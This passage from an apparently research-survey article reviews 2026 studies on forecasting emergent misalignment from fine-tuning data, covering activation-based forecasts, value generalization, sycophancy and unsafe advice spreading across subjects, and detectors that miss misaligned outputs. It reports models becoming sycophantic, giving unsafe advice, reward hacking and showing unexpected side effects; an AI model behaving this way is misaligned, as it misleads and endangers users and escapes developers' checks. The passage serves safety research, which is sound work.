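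All the training runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and each dataset had about 1,000 examples. The results therefore don't show whether anyone could forecast the reward hacking that coding agents learn during reinforcement learning.

### Looking inside the network

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can try using it to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's internal activity over a candidate dataset, then added that average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, without fine-tuning it. They treated the changed answers as a forecast of how the model would behave after fine-tuning on that dataset. This took about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

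The forecasts varied in accuracy. One dataset looked harmless but raised the rate at which a Qwen3 model named the panda as its favourite animal from 13 to 30 percent, and the method predicted 26. Another raised its preference for Ronald Reagan from 9 to 98 percent, but the method predicted 22. A third was supposed to make the model favour New York City. The method predicted a rise from 76 to 83 percent, but the rate fell to 3. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added signal and reported the best result, but the best strength would be hard to choose before knowing the actual outcome.

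In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly how training a model to follow one value, such as honesty, affects its other values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave and fine-tuned four open models on one value at a time. They then tested each fine-tuned model on about 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict.

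To predict the effects, the researchers measured how similar each pair of values was. Comparing written descriptions of the values hardly worked, with a rank correlation of 0.05 with the real effects (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order). Comparing the model's internal activity when it gave answers for and against each value worked much better, with a correlation of 0.45. No measure of similarity could have reached 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first. The researchers put the ceiling at about 0.89, so their best methods found a real pattern but missed most of it.

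They also used these measurements to sort values into four groups, then checked whether values in the same group had similar effects in training. On their scale, 0 means a grouping does no better than a random one. Their grouping scored 2.61, compared with 1.62 and 0.95 for two existing schemes based on theories of human values or on written descriptions. Safety researchers could test aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty in a similar way, by checking whether failures in the same category have similar warning signs or respond to the same remedies. A clearly defined category can still do badly on such a test, as the written descriptions did here.

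Preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use in training, may be easier to forecast from. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) used features of one such dataset to predict how a Llama model's answers would change, and their predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation. Many of the changes concerned formatting, standard refusal phrases and an assistant-like tone, which are much easier to predict than a side effect nobody can see in the data because they are visible in the answers.

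### From one subject to another

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model can measure its behaviour on the training subject and estimate the rest. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, varying settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data. They then compared the share of bad answers on that subject with the share on others. The two shares followed a simple rule:

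Φ⁻¹(share elsewhere) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(share on the training subject).

Here Φ is the bell-curve function from the calculation of structural failure, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If a were −0.5 and b were 0.8, both invented values, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 31 percent of the time. If its rate of unsafe medical advice rose to 84 percent, its rate for home repairs would rise to about 62 percent.

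For a given pair of subjects, models of different sizes and from different companies fell close to the same line. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the predictions typically explained 94 percent of the variation in sycophancy and 67 percent of the variation in unsafe advice. There were exceptions. When models learned unsafe advice about extreme sports, the slope b for medical advice was 0.16 for OLMo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models.

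Changing most training settings moved a model along its line, so misbehaviour spread less only when the model had learned less of it. Updating only the last three layers gave a flatter line for unsafe advice than updating only the first three. From medicine to home repairs, for example, the slope b was 0.37 instead of 0.63. A developer could update only the last three layers to limit the spread of bad advice without knowing every subject it might reach. But developers can't use the line to reject a dataset before training, because the forecast starts from the trained model's behaviour.

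### Well-learned tasks spread misalignment further

How far misalignment spreads seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) wrote misaligned answers for four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) in each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport). They fine-tuned each model on one of the twelve combinations and tested it on all of them. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine generally misbehaved more when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical text. This fits an earlier result by Li and colleagues, who reduced misalignment by rewriting harmful advice as code.

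Askin and colleagues then built an artificial language to control everything a small network learned. Each task in it had two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily called misaligned. They trained the network to give the aligned answer, measured its accuracy on six tasks, and fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one subject at a time. Misalignment spread further to other subjects on the tasks the network had learned best.

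The pattern weakened but remained when the researchers divided the spread of misalignment by the amount in the training subject. They did this because hard tasks might be harder to corrupt, which would leave less misalignment to spread. They suggest that a network handles a well-learned task the same way in every subject, so a change made in one subject carries over to the others.

The network's early training also affected the spread. When the share of misaligned answers in that training rose from about a third to 100 percent, the spread on the hardest task grew from 7 to 15 percent. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15 and 18 percent.

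Six artificial tasks are weak evidence, and the "misaligned" answers harmed no one. Still, the result would be a problem for a developer who relied on the model's uncertainty to warn of misalignment. A network is usually less certain on tasks it has learned badly, so an uncertainty alarm would tend to flag the tasks from which misalignment spread least.

### Whether any signal is an uncertainty category

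Two of the four signals in Chen and colleagues' forecaster, the base rate and the prior tendency, resemble aleatory uncertainty. Both are frequencies, and the forecaster uses them as an engineer uses a part's failure rate, without accounting for what causes the failures. The other two signals, coherence and breadth, describe the contents of a dataset. Reading a dataset reduces epistemic uncertainty, but so does every other measurement, and nobody could have worked out from the category that they should look for a broad push toward misbehaviour. The researchers took that idea from earlier studies of emergent misalignment.

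None of these studies sorted its cases by aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty to see whether the labels improved a forecast, and none used ensemble disagreement to predict misalignment. Chen and colleagues had the data for a similar test, because each coherence score averages five readings by the same AI model. The spread among the five readings could have served as a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but the formula uses only their average.

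Disagreement predicts ordinary errors under some conditions. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tests it on world models, networks that predict what will happen next in an environment. For predictions one step ahead in familiar conditions, disagreement identified the worst quarter with an AUROC of 0.80, about the same as the alignment forecaster's. Over longer predictions, the AUROC fell from 0.77 at the first step to 0.62 by the fifteenth. Both error and disagreement grow with each step, so when the researchers pooled all the steps, a step counter ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. A pooled AUROC can therefore overstate how well disagreement predicts errors, as it did for the base rate.

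Li and colleagues came closest to a test on misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's internal activity. Such distances are commonly used to detect unfamiliar inputs, and Deep SVDD did something similar in CoinRun. Distance predicted misalignment well, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The prompts nearest to the training data drew the worst answers, whereas detectors of this kind normally flag the farthest inputs.

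That figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts misalignment, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from whichever layer of the network gave the best result. Distance also stopped being predictive when the researchers added random tokens to a prompt or reworded it, although such changes could alter the model's behaviour a great deal. Nor is the result quite a fair test of epistemic uncertainty, because a question about history may be far from a set of bad medical advice and still be familiar from the model's earlier training. Still, the result shows that a developer who checked only prompts unlike the fine-tuning data would have been testing those less likely to produce misaligned answers.

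### Failures that are not on the list

*Alignment Forecasting* scores forecasts only on its list of 16 failure modes. If the fine-tuned model also developed a seventeenth kind of misbehaviour, a forecaster that missed it could still get a perfect Brier score of 0, and one that predicted it would get no credit.

The list has no entry for discrimination or for admiring Nazis. It also doesn't cover a case mentioned in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), in which a model trained on outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century.

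Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all. Their breadth signal might help, since it correlated at 0.79 with the number of listed failures that emerged. They propose hiding some failure modes during the forecaster's training and checking whether it can still flag them. This experiment would be useful, and it is the closest any of this work comes to forecasting an ontological gap, but the hidden failures would be ones that researchers had already named. Old bird names don't push a model toward misbehaviour in any obvious way, so a dataset of them would probably get a low breadth score.

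Another approach is to ask an open question. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but have side effects a reader wouldn't expect, and found 6,575 for eight target behaviours. For one measure of surprise, they give an AI model a dataset and ask it to name four possible side effects, without showing it any options. A second model then judges how closely the guesses match the target. The survey about emergent misalignment apparently had no open question like this.

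They also tested people on 64 of the datasets, in a task where guessing would be right half the time. Machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63 percent of trials, and a leading language model did so in 86 percent. This task was easier than the one in *Alignment Forecasting*, where language models did much worse, because it required recognising which behaviour a dataset encourages rather than judging whether the effect would be large enough to count.

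The researchers chose the eight behaviours before the search began, and even on the open question, a guess counts as correct only if it matches the target. If a model's guess is a different side effect that the dataset does cause, it still counts as wrong.
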